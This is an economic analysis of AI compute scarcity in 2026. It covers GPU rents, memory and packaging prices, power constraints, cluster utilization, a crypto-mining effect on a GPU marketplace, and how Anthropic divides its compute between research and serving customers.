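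Rents for older chips in the United States also suggest that new chips are scarce. Owners have already paid for the older chips, so they will rent them out for anything above running costs, and competition from newer chips should push rents down. SemiAnalysis estimates that Blackwell chips now produce up to 30 times as many tokens per second on frontier workloads as Hopper chips did a year ago, partly because of better software. Yet the posted rental price of an H100 (a Hopper chip) is about half that of a B200 (a Blackwell chip). H100s can still offer the best value for certain training jobs, which explains some of their price, but renters would not pay so much for them if there were enough new chips.

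### Whether high rents mean research is short of compute

A rental price above supply cost doesn't show which buyers are responsible for it, but customers of finished models are the obvious candidates. SemiAnalysis attributes the surge of early 2026 to image and video generation and to AI agents that carry out long tasks, above all Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter. In another post from April, Tunguz (2026) links the shortage to outages at Anthropic and to products that OpenAI cancelled, both of which are problems with serving models to users.

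The rents of different chips support this reading to some extent. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, which helps most in serving large models. Between January and October 2026, H200 rents rose 160% and H100 rents rose 35%, according to Asianet Newsable. A surge in training demand alone would not obviously raise H200 rents so much more. However, higher memory prices would also raise the H200's replacement cost more than the H100's, so the comparison suggests a surge in demand for serving models but does not prove it.

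Even if serving caused the rise in rental prices, it also makes research more expensive, because a lab that uses a B300 for an experiment gives up the $7 an hour that a customer would pay. The rise does not mean that the experiment has become more valuable.

Higher server prices are a weaker explanation for the rise in rents. Memory prices rose several-fold in the year to early 2026, and server makers raised their prices by much more than their component costs rose. In the formula, each extra $1,000 on the price of a GPU adds 4 cents to the hourly cost with a six-year life and 6 cents with a three-year life. The B300's rent rose by $2.64 over the year to late November 2026. For server prices alone to explain that, a GPU that costs $75,000 now would have had to cost about $9,000 a year earlier with a six-year life, or $32,000 with a three-year life. The available evidence doesn't suggest a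 change that large, so most of the increase must have other causes.

Hoarding could account for some of the rise in GPU rents. In early 2026, customers with on-demand instances kept them through price increases because they doubted they would get them back, and neoclouds hurried to buy hardware before it became more expensive. Both behaviors raise rents even if people do no more computing. A hoarded chip counts as occupied even when it is idle. Some renters sublet parts of their clusters, though, which puts idle chips back in use.

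Supply also fell short for reasons unrelated to research. After server prices jumped, some operators delayed or abandoned projects whose returns no longer looked good enough. Later in the year, lenders pulled back. Arkady Volozh, the chief executive of Nebius, said that asset-backed finance and debt markets had temporarily dried up, but that Nebius had enough money for its planned expansion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nebius CEO Admits Neocloud Financing Has Tightened*. IT-Online reports that neoclouds' net debt has risen sharply since the start of 2026, so tighter lending can quickly slow the arrival of new chips and leave labs short of compute.

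Power and construction problems also cause delays. According to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A 'Good Day' For Neoclouds*, Nebius fell behind on a New Jersey site for Microsoft when it switched from temporary to permanent power, and the neocloud IREN pushed back another site after a design change and a supplier's delay. The article also describes a $6.3 billion agreement under which Nvidia can buy capacity that CoreWeave, a large neocloud, has failed to sell. A provider with a backup buyer has less reason to cut prices when demand weakens, so rents may fall more slowly in a glut than they rose in the shortage.

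In November 2026, some cloud capacity lost its Chinese customers, which provides a partial test of whether scarcity keeps rents high. Nvidia had told cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, and Washington then announced limits on data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. Asian providers began looking for American buyers, and Ronit Jain, the chief executive of Liquid Compute, attributes the 7% fall in B300 rents to this extra supply. If scarcity keeps rents high, extra supply should lower them. However, Washington announced its rule only a week before the November reading, so some of the fall probably came earlier. One data centre operator in Singapore also expected the quota to make providers withdraw capacity instead.

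In February and March 2026, a lab without a contract could hardly rent a cluster at any price, so compute was a binding constraint in the strict sense. By November, sellers were looking for buyers at about $7 an hour, and a lab that could use what they offered was limited only by its budget.

Frontier labs, however, need thousands of GPUs in one place with fast links between them, so spare capacity scattered across several Asian data centres does not meet their needs. Small clusters can be available while a lab waits a year for a large one. New large deals did not get cheaper that autumn either. On 17 September, the day Nebius confirmed its price rise, CoreWeave said it was signing contracts at higher prices, according to CNA's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. Nebius had signed four contracts averaging more than $1 billion each in the previous quarter.

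## Prices of memory, chip packaging and electricity

Renting out a GPU requires a processor with memory attached, a server, and a building with a large power supply. If any of these runs short, fewer GPUs come into service and rents rise, so rents alone don't show which one is scarce. But they come from different suppliers, whose prices, profit margins and delivery dates give separate evidence about each.

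TSMC of Taiwan prints Nvidia's processors on silicon discs called wafers. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory of computers. They sell most of it for servers, PCs and phones, and stack the rest into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging mounts the processor and its HBM stacks on a shared base. Server makers build these packages into machines, which cloud companies need data centers with power and cooling to run.

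### Memory

Memory has had the steepest published price rises of these parts. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026 the contract price of DDR5, the standard type for servers, would reach about five times its year-earlier level, and that of LPDDR5, a low-power type, about four times. The Korea Herald's *Memory supercycle builds as HBM demand lifts Samsung, SK hynix earnings* (2025) reports that a DRAM contract price had already risen from $3.75 in January 2025 to $19.50 in November, when makers reportedly held only two to three weeks of stock. Server DRAM rose less at first, by 64% in the second half of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026).

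TrendForce, a research firm that tracks memory prices, repeatedly underestimated the rise. In October 2025 it raised its forecast for the fourth-quarter increase in ordinary DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23%, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). Contract prices rose 45–50%, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). In February 2026 the firm raised its first-quarter forecast from 55–60% to 90–95%, in *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026).

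Memory price increases slowed later in 2026, to an expected 10–15% in the fourth quarter. By then, long-term agreements capped the price of nearly half of all purchases, according to *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, and PC and phone makers were close to the most they could pay. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that the shortage eased.

Makers and buyers negotiate HBM prices once a year, so the 2026 price missed the quarterly jumps in ordinary DRAM prices. TrendForce estimates that HBM takes 22% of the industry's DRAM wafers in 2026 but supplies only 9% of its bits, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *集邦：DRAM供不應求！供應商握HBM定價主導權 估明年合約價倍數上漲* (2026). A bit of HBM therefore uses nearly three times as much wafer as a bit of ordinary DRAM. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) puts the manufacturing cost of HBM at about three times that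 of ordinary DRAM, yet reports that the two sold at nearly the same price per bit in the second quarter.

Memory makers could thus earn more per wafer from server modules than from HBM, which gave them a reason to supply less HBM than AI chipmakers wanted. Because the price of HBM was settled for the year, buyers could not simply buy more at that price, so HBM was a binding input in the strict sense. SK hynix put demand for its HBM at twice what it could deliver, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax (*Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta*, 2026). The true gap is probably smaller, because customers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need.

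Negotiations for 2027 should close much of the gap between HBM's price and its value. Samsung reportedly asked for a price in the mid-to-high $4 range per gigabit for HBM4, the newest generation, compared with about $1.50 for its current HBM3E (The Tribune, *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027*, 2026). Part of that increase pays for HBM4's greater complexity. TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise 121% in 2027.

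Estimates of the overall DRAM shortage vary widely. In March 2026 Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, which controls SK hynix, said that the supply of memory wafers trailed demand by more than 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026). TrendForce estimates that DRAM supply in 2026 is only 1–2% short. The two figures may measure demand at different prices. At the prices of early 2025, phone and PC makers would have bought far more memory than they did in 2026, when Gartner expected PC shipments to fall by 10.4% and phone shipments by 8.4%. Prices can rise sharply even if the shortage is only 1–2% after those buyers have cut back, because a cloud company that has paid for a server's processors will pay very high prices for the memory to run them.

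### How long the memory shortage will last

Kwak Noh-jung, SK hynix's chief executive, has repeatedly said that the memory shortage will last until at least 2030. He has had something to gain each time, because investors who believe the forecast will pay more for the company's shares and customers who believe it will sign five-year contracts at today's prices. In July 2026, on the day SK hynix shares began trading on the Nasdaq, he said that demand would exceed capacity even beyond 2030 (TechCentral, *More bad news for memory prices*, 2026). In August, at the groundbreaking of a plant in Indiana, he said that the shortage would last until the end of 2030 (东方财富网, *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年*, 2026). The company repeated the forecast with its October results, when its shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026).

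Outside forecasters expect relief sooner. The bank UBS expected DRAM to stay undersupplied until at least the second quarter of 2028. TrendForce expects quarterly price rises to shrink to 0–5% in the second half of 2027, and the research firm Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around mid-2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

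Signed contracts are better evidence than sellers' forecasts. SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 large customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Its claim to be "effectively sold out" through 2029 is looser, because it also counts volumes still under discussion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026). Nvidia would prefer cheap memory, but its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in spring 2026 to $279 billion in the summer and $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory deals. About 93% of the total falls due by January 2029. Commitments are always smaller for later years, but this schedule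 fits UBS's date better than Kwak's.

SK hynix's own investment is harder to interpret. The company plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, less than half of its operating profit in the third quarter alone, and to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders. Much of that payout comes from selling a stake in another memory maker, Kioxia. A company expecting four more years of shortage might build faster. SK hynix may be unable to, since Chey said adding wafers takes four to five years, and the new Samsung and Micron plants in South Korea and Japan will not produce before about 2028. It may also prefer not to, because building too much would shrink its margin.

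### Who collects the scarcity rent

Supplier margins show which suppliers keep the difference between price and cost. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of making the product, and operating margin also subtracts research and overheads.

| Supplier | Measure | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Company forecast for the next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (quarter ending in October) | Gross margin | 73.4% | 74.8% | 71–72% |
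| TSMC | Gross margin | 59.5% | 66.4% | 65–67% |
| SK hynix | Operating margin | 47% | 80% | – |

SK hynix's operating margin is now higher than Nvidia's gross margin. The SK hynix figures come from Infobae's *SK Hynix logra ventas récord y triplica el beneficio* (2026) and those for TSMC from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

The rise in SK hynix's operating margin gives a rough estimate of its rent. The company had third-quarter revenue of 104.6 trillion won and operating costs of about 21.3 trillion. At the previous year's 47% margin, revenue on the same costs would have been about 40 trillion won, so roughly 64 trillion won, or $48 billion, came from the higher margin. Better products account for some of this, but 47% was already a boom-time margin, so the calculation also leaves out some rent.

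Nvidia's margin, by contrast, was 74.6% in autumn 2024, according to NVIDIA (2025), and stayed within about a point and a half of that in the next two autumns, while H100 rents fell and then recovered. A margin this steady looks more like the markup of a dominant seller than a result of scarcity. Some of Nvidia's restraint on prices may also be deliberate. It has honoured old orders at the agreed prices while its components became more expensive, which is the main reason it expects a lower margin. On forecast revenue of $130 billion, a fall of about three points costs Nvidia roughly $4 billion in a quarter. That is small next to SK hynix's gain, so most of the money going to memory makers must come from other buyers, such as cloud companies and the makers of servers, PCs and phones.

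Nvidia plans new prices for its next fiscal year, which starts in early 2027. Part of the 2026 rise in memory prices will therefore reach labs only when their suppliers buy the next batch of chips.

### Wafers and packaging

TSMC faces little competition in making the most advanced processors, yet its gross margin rose by only seven percentage points in a year. It seems to leave much of the extra profit from scarcity to its customers and to ration wafers rather than sell them to the highest bidder, so its prices are a poor measure of how scarce wafers are. SemiAnalysis counted TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers among the parts in short supply in early 2026.

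张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that strong demand led TSMC to add another 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028. Its second Arizona plant, already built, will start production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. TSMC has nearly 25 projects under construction worldwide. A plant added in 2026 takes about two years to produce wafers, so extra money does little to shorten the wait. In October, TSMC raised its 2026 sales growth forecast to 44% but left its capital budget at $60–64 billion.

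Chip packaging has no public price. AI chips usually use TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in October 2026 that demand remained strong and that the company would ensure enough capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC has a reason to reassure customers, who might otherwise take their packaging elsewhere. Nvidia is spreading its orders and has announced agreements with SPIL for packaging and with Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Kinsus for substrates, the boards that packaged chips sit on. Packaging is clearly tight, but memory accounts for most of the latest rise in Nvidia's commitments, so memory was probably tighter in late 2026.

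### Power and data-centre space

On the BG2 podcast at the start of November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft had chips in its inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to power. The remark gave Microsoft an excuse for not selling more cloud services. But it is more credible because it was also awkward for Microsoft, since it implied that the company had tied up money in chips too early.

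Less than three weeks later Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that cloud GPUs were sold out. Both statements can be true, because customers rent chips that are already running, and a cloud company can sell out of those while it has more sitting in boxes. Huang had chips to sell, however, so he had no reason to stress a shortage of powered buildings.

Electricity markets also came under strain. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern American states, including Virginia, which has many data centres. It holds auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. It then hit a price cap for the years starting in June 2026 and June 2027, at $329.17 and $333.44. Data centres were only part of the cause, since power plants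 had also closed and PJM had changed how it counts their reliability. A capped price does not reflect the full severity of a shortage, and in the December 2025 auction PJM secured about 6.6 gigawatts less than its reliability target.

These prices add little to the cost of compute. At the 2.1 kilowatts per GPU used in the rental calculation, $333.44 per megawatt-day comes to about 70 cents a day, or 3 cents an hour, for a chip that rents for about $7 an hour. By the same calculation, an idle B300 with a six-year life costs its owner about $65 a day, over 90 times the capacity payment. An owner with uninstalled chips would pay many times the market price for power, but paying more cannot get a building connected to the grid within a week, so power shortages show up mainly as delays.

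Operators will pay to shorten those delays. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that prices of data-centre space and gas turbines had jumped along with memory prices. Turbines let operators generate electricity on site instead of waiting for the grid. Nvidia has agreed to provide up to $105 billion in credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. A chip seller has little reason to offer such support unless a shortage of data centres, or of lenders willing to finance them, might limit its sales.

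### Telling a chip shortage from a power shortage

High GPU rents are compatible with a shortage of either chips or power, since running a GPU takes both the chip and a powered place to put it. If power is short, chips sit idle while power and data-centre space become expensive, whereas a chip shortage leaves finished data halls empty and makes chips expensive or unavailable.

Rising H100 rents point to a shortage of chips in early 2026. In the benchmark results that Nvidia cites, Blackwell does ten times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. A cloud company with spare Blackwells but no spare power should therefore replace its H100s with them, which would make H100s cheap to rent. The evidence is imperfect, because long leases tie up some halls and many older halls lack the liquid cooling that the densest Blackwell systems need.

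Installation speed also helps show which input is scarcest. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers got its newest systems, Vera Rubin, into production in about one month, half the time they took with the previous generation. If so, those customers had data center halls ready. Nvidia also says that demand exceeds its supply, but this is weak evidence because it says so in most quarters and has a commercial incentive to do so.

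Companies face different shortages, so Microsoft's problem in late 2025 may be consistent with the industry's in 2026. A cloud company that solves its power problem can then run short of memory. Across the industry, the evidence for 2026 suggests that chips, and especially their memory, were the scarcest input, although power delays kept some sites out of service.

### Whether a short component holds research back

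Higher HBM prices moderately raise the cost of a chip. A chip with 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of HBM, the top of the range for custom AI chips in 2026, needs about $3,500 of memory at $1.50 per gigabit and about $10,400 at $4.50. If the chip seller passes on only the extra $6,900, the supply cost rises by about 28 cents an hour with a six-year chip life and 41 cents with a three-year life. If the seller adds its usual margin of about 73%, the chip's price rises by about $25,600 and the hourly cost by $1.00 to $1.50.

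Labs may not pay all of that, because where rents exceed the supply cost, a higher cost first reduces the owner's scarcity rent. Rents rise further only if the higher cost discourages companies from installing chips, as it did when server makers raised their prices in early 2026.

The number of chips matters more, since HBM may limit how many the industry can make. 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026) reports that several chipmakers are considering stacks of eight memory layers instead of twelve to get round that limit. The same number of layers would make 50% more stacks, and so potentially 50% more chips, each with a third less memory. TrendForce expects the shorter stacks to cost 10–20% more per gigabit, so each would still cost 20–27% less than a twelve-layer stack.

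Less memory per chip would hurt serving large models most, because the model and the text it is processing have to fit in memory. Experiments on small models would lose much less, so research could gain from a larger supply of cheaper chips if labs do not use them all for customers. Large training runs could also use these chips, but they would have to spread the model over more of them, and the chips would then spend more time exchanging data.

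Memory could also crowd out cloud companies' other spending. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the big cloud companies' capital spending will rise 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, while memory's share of it rises from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If total capital spending in 2025 was 100, spending on everything except memory, including processors, buildings and power, would fall about 9%, from 105 in 2026 to 95 in 2027.

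That forecast is probably too extreme. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to invest about $851 billion in 2026 and $1.15 trillion in 2027, and Gartner (2026) forecasts worldwide memory revenue of $837 billion and $1.076 trillion for the same years. If memory took the shares of this investment that TrendForce forecasts, a handful of companies would buy 48% of the world's memory in 2026 and 73% in 2027. Gartner also expects revenue from all other chips to grow by 20% in 2027. The forecasters may count different companies, but even a milder forecast would mean that part of each cloud company's larger budget buys no additional compute. TrendForce notes that some cloud companies already have negative free cash flow, and it treats the effect of memory prices on their investment as an open question.

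A power delay affects research more abruptly. Cheaper chips don't help a lab whose new cluster has no electricity yet, and the lab has to postpone the experiments it planned for that cluster or run them elsewhere. It can rent chips in the meantime, but mostly in blocks too small for the largest training runs.

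## Cluster utilization and rationing of compute

A lab that can't get more chips can still try to get more work out of the ones it has. How much more it can get depends on their utilization, a word people use for several different measurements.

Occupancy, the share of chips rented or assigned to a job, is the loosest measure of utilization because a chip still counts as occupied hours after its job has crashed.

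Busy time is the share of time a chip spends running any program. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports this figure as "GPU utilization". A chip that runs one small calculation after another without a pause scores 100%, even if most of its arithmetic units are idle.

Model FLOP utilization, or MFU, is the useful arithmetic a job performs as a share of the chips' theoretical maximum. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 FLOPs a second in the number format most used for training, so a job that gets 3 × 10^14 useful FLOPs a second from each H800 has an MFU of about 30%.

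Suppose a lab assigns all 10,000 H800s in a cluster to one training run, so that occupancy is 100%. The run loses 10% of its time to breakdowns and to repeating the work they destroyed. For a quarter of the remaining time, the chips exchange data with one another. While they calculate, they reach 45% of their top speed, because memory delivers numbers more slowly than the processor could use them. The MFU is then

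0.90 × 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.30

The monitoring tool could still show the chips as busy about 90% of the time, because exchanging data also counts as running a program.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, use a formula that turns MFU into money:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

At $2 per GPU-hour and 30% MFU, a run that needs 10^25 FLOP would occupy this cluster for 39 days and cost $18.7 million. At the chips' theoretical maximum, it would take 12 days and cost $5.6 million. No run reaches that maximum, but raising MFU to 36% would save six days and $3.1 million.

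### Measured and assumed values

Most MFU figures in public estimates of training costs are assumptions. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for both pre-training, the long first stage of training on a large body of text, and fine-tuning on worked examples. Their range is lower than Epoch AI's usual one because the H800 has slower memory and slower links between chips than the H100. Meta measured 38% to 43% when it trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on up to about 16,000 H100s.

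Reinforcement learning has a lower MFU. In this stage, the model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Generating the attempts is the same work as serving customers. It takes much of the computing time and leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Denain and Wu assume an MFU of 5% to 20% in the body of their article but 1% to 10% in its appendix. The discrepancy matters because the same arithmetic costs 20 times as much at 1% as at 20%.

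The paper gives no figure for model FLOP utilization (MFU) in experiments, only reasons to expect it to be lower than in a final training run. Jobs fail, researchers stop to debug them, and chips sit idle between runs. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer useful operations than a dollar spent on a final run.

### What occupancy and MFU imply together

When a cluster is full but its MFU is low, hiring engineers may be a cheaper way to get more compute than renting chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the cluster in the example costs $175 million a year. Raising its MFU from 30% to 36% would yield as much extra arithmetic as 2,000 more chips, which rent for $35 million a year. If ten engineers could achieve and maintain that improvement, hiring them would be cheaper than renting the chips as long as each engineer cost less than $3.5 million a year. A lab that badly needs more chips but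 hasn't made such an improvement is probably short of engineers too.

But a low MFU is not always waste. An MFU of 10% in reinforcement learning may be close to what the hardware allows, so it makes sense to compare it with the best anyone has achieved on the same kind of work. Labs may also accept a low MFU in experiments, because getting an answer today instead of next week may be worth more than the unused chip time.

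Low occupancy suggests that compute is not the scarce input, since a lab short of chips would be unlikely to leave them unassigned. But a lab can be short of chips and still have idle ones, mostly for practical reasons. A cluster that serves users needs enough chips for the busiest hour, so it can be full every afternoon and average 70% occupancy over the day. Spare chips may also be too few or too scattered for the waiting job.

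A full cluster with a high MFU is the best evidence of a compute shortage that utilization figures can provide, but the work may still have little value. Cryptocurrency miners were an extreme example of this in 2026.

### The vast.ai experiment

Pearl, a blockchain launched around March 2026, pays its coin to people whose machines multiply large matrices, the operation that dominates AI computing. Its promoters claimed that the same work would run AI models. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) found that the network accepts matrices of random numbers and that the main mining program appears to contain no code for running AI models. During mining, monitoring tools showed GPUs busy 95% to 100% of the time, although they did no AI work.

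Mining raised the occupancy of budget GPUs on the marketplace from about 57% to 94%, and their prices rose by about 38%.

| GPU | Price per hour before | Price per hour after | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3070 | $0.05 | $0.09 | 56% to 92% |
| RTX 3080 | $0.09 | $0.12 | 49% to 95% |
| RTX 3090 | $0.15 | $0.20 | 60% to 97% |
| RTX A4000 | $0.09 | $0.12 | 47% to 87% |
| RTX 4090 | $0.34 | $0.51 | 64% to 97% |

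Demand for AI was growing at the same time, so Basu used datacentre GPUs, the H100 and H200, as a comparison group. Most miners avoided these because they cost more to rent, and their prices rose by about 15%. Subtracting 15 from 38 leaves 23 percentage points as the effect of mining. This is valid only if prices in both groups would have moved in parallel without Pearl. Basu notes that six months of stable prices beforehand support that assumption but don't prove it.

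The comparison group also included some mining. About 3.6% of the 8,012 mining machines that Basu classified were at least as fast as an H100, and some renters who lost their cheap GPUs may have moved up to better ones. Both effects would have raised datacentre prices and made the 23-point estimate too low. Anything else that raised demand only for cheap GPUs that spring would have made it too high. The comparison also relies on a thin market, as Basu found only ten H100 offers when he collected prices on 31 May.

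Basu gives the 38% in one place as the change in the two weeks after the mining program's public release on 15 May, and in another as the change since Pearl's launch, which affects how abrupt the shock appears. The RTX 3090 has the clearest timeline. Between the launch and mid-May, its occupancy rose from 57% to 77% while its price stayed at about 15 cents. Within days of the release, occupancy passed 95%, and within two weeks the median price nearly doubled, from 14.5 to 27.6 cents.

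That pattern makes sense in a market with idle machines, where an owner who raises the price loses customers to a competitor. Overall, occupancy rose from 57% to 94%, which means customers rented 65% more machines, while the price rose 38%. Basu describes this response as close to proportional, but that compares the percentage increase in price with the 37-point rise in occupancy.

Vast.ai had 43% of its budget machines idle when the miners arrived, but a cloud company that has sold out its frontier clusters has no such reserve. The same jump in demand there would raise prices much more, or lengthen the queue if contracts fix the price. Basu estimates that Vast.ai had about 2,000 budget machines, while a single 50-megawatt deal for a frontier lab covers roughly 24,000 GPUs. Consumer cards without fast links to one another cannot replace a frontier cluster, so the miners mainly displaced independent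 researchers and small firms.

The order of events is easier to generalize than the numbers. Occupancy changed about two months before the price did, which fits SemiAnalysis's view of the on-demand market.

### How labs and their suppliers ration compute

When a cluster is full and its price stays fixed, someone has to decide who goes without compute. Labs decide among their customers and their own research teams, and cloud companies decide among the labs.

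Rate limits, which cap a customer's usage over a given period, are the most visible form of rationing. They are ambiguous evidence of a compute shortage, because subscribers on a flat monthly fee pay nothing extra for each request, so a lab would need some cap even if it had plenty of chips. Evidence is stronger when a lab tightens its limits or applies them to customers who pay for each use.

Labs are unlikely to cancel products just to appear busy, because doing so gives up future revenue. In April 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute", a remark that Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, quotes from the Wall Street Journal. He also reports that Anthropic limited its newest model to about 40 organisations, but this is weaker evidence of a shortage because security was part of the reason.

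Suppliers can also ration through contract terms. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% that spring and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. For a startup that needs chips for six months, the longer minimum raised the total cost more than the 20% increase did, but an index of hourly rates would not show it.

Research teams inside a lab normally don't pay for the chips they use, so a queue can form at almost any supply of chips. A long queue is therefore weak evidence of scarcity unless one knows which jobs are waiting. How a lab divides its chips between research and paying customers is better evidence, because the lab gives up revenue when it uses chips for research.

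Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October 2026 and amended in November, gives a rough picture of how the company divides its compute. Anthropic manages its compute as one pool and assigns it to wherever it is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), but it does not disclose how it decides. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year. Each dollar spent on serving brought in almost $7 of revenue.

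If Anthropic had customers waiting, as it says, it could have moved chips from research to serving and earned several dollars for each dollar of compute. It chose not to, so its managers must have thought the research was worth more than that revenue. This would put the shadow price of research compute at Anthropic far above any market rent. However, the $7 earned per dollar of compute is an average, and waiting customers may pay much less than those already being served. Cloud companies that resell Claude also take a cut. Some of the research may run at night on chips that serve customers during the day, and moving those hours to serving would earn little.

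Cloud companies may in turn be rationing compute to Anthropic. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) relays reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were not supplying enough capacity because they increasingly saw the company as a competitor. That motive is not very convincing, because the three companies' clouds brought in almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, and two of the companies have signed contracts with it worth more than $100 billion each. They may instead be short of chips themselves.

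### What Anthropic pays for more compute

Anthropic states in its prospectus that it has always been short of compute, in the sense that "customer demand exceeds available compute". Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives the statement some weight, but it also makes the company look good to people deciding whether to buy shares. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said much the same at Davos in January 2025, according to the Russian technology site Ferra.ru, after three months in which user numbers had jumped. Because the company made a similar claim both times, the statements don't show whether the shortage got better or worse in between.

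Anthropic's revenue per compute dollar, which is revenue divided by all spending on compute and infrastructure, rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic explains that it had bought its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it could not adjust the amount to match demand within the period. When customers arrived faster than planned, revenue rose while spending stayed nearly fixed. On this reading, the ratio measures how far demand exceeded the company's forecast.

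The share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to serving customers fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% in the first half of 2026, so a shift of chips from research to customers doesn't explain the rise in the ratio. Revenue per dollar spent on serving rose about sixfold, from $1.14 to $6.84, which accounts for the whole increase. More efficient models and better-paying uses could both have contributed. So could a shortage, since a lab that can't serve everyone will drop the least profitable uses first.

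In the third quarter of 2026, revenue per dollar of compute fell 17% from the previous quarter, to about $1.72. Revenue was $16.96 billion, and compute cost about $9.9 billion, which is the nine-month total of $18.8 billion less Tom's Hardware's figure for the first half.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments over the same three months. The company says that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, but does not say how much more. If the short-term capacity cost about 52% more, the premium alone would explain the whole fall in revenue per compute dollar. A premium of that size is plausible, since in November the Liquid Compute index for the B300 was 43% above the median posted price for reserved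 capacity.

If Anthropic paid a 43% premium for short-term compute, the quarter's compute would have cost about $8.4 billion at multi-year rates, 50% more than it spent on compute in the second quarter. Revenue grew by 47%, so compute and revenue would have grown at about the same pace, as one would expect of a company whose sales depend on its capacity. The estimate is crude, because the chips may not be B300s. Some of the second quarter's compute was probably short-term too, since the $5.0 billion of short-term spending exceeds the $4.3 billion rise in compute costs between the two quarters.

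These purchases also help show whether compute was a binding constraint in the strict sense. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so money was not the obstacle. If Anthropic can rent as many short-term chips as it likes, its shadow price of compute equals the short-term rate, and the gap between that rate and the multi-year rate shows how much it wants more long-term capacity. If suppliers limit what it can rent, the shadow price is above the short-term rate. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), so it still found additional hours worth the higher short-term rate.

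### Short capacity or softening demand

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. Growth rates tend to fall as a company gets bigger, but the increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Growth may have slowed because Anthropic didn't have enough compute to serve all its customers, or because customers were losing interest, in which case compute was not the constraint.

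Anthropic's spending is evidence of a compute shortage, since a company would be unlikely to pay a premium for chips at short notice while demand was fading. But most of Anthropic's compute goes to research and training, so some of the chip time it bought at a premium may have gone there rather than to serving customers.

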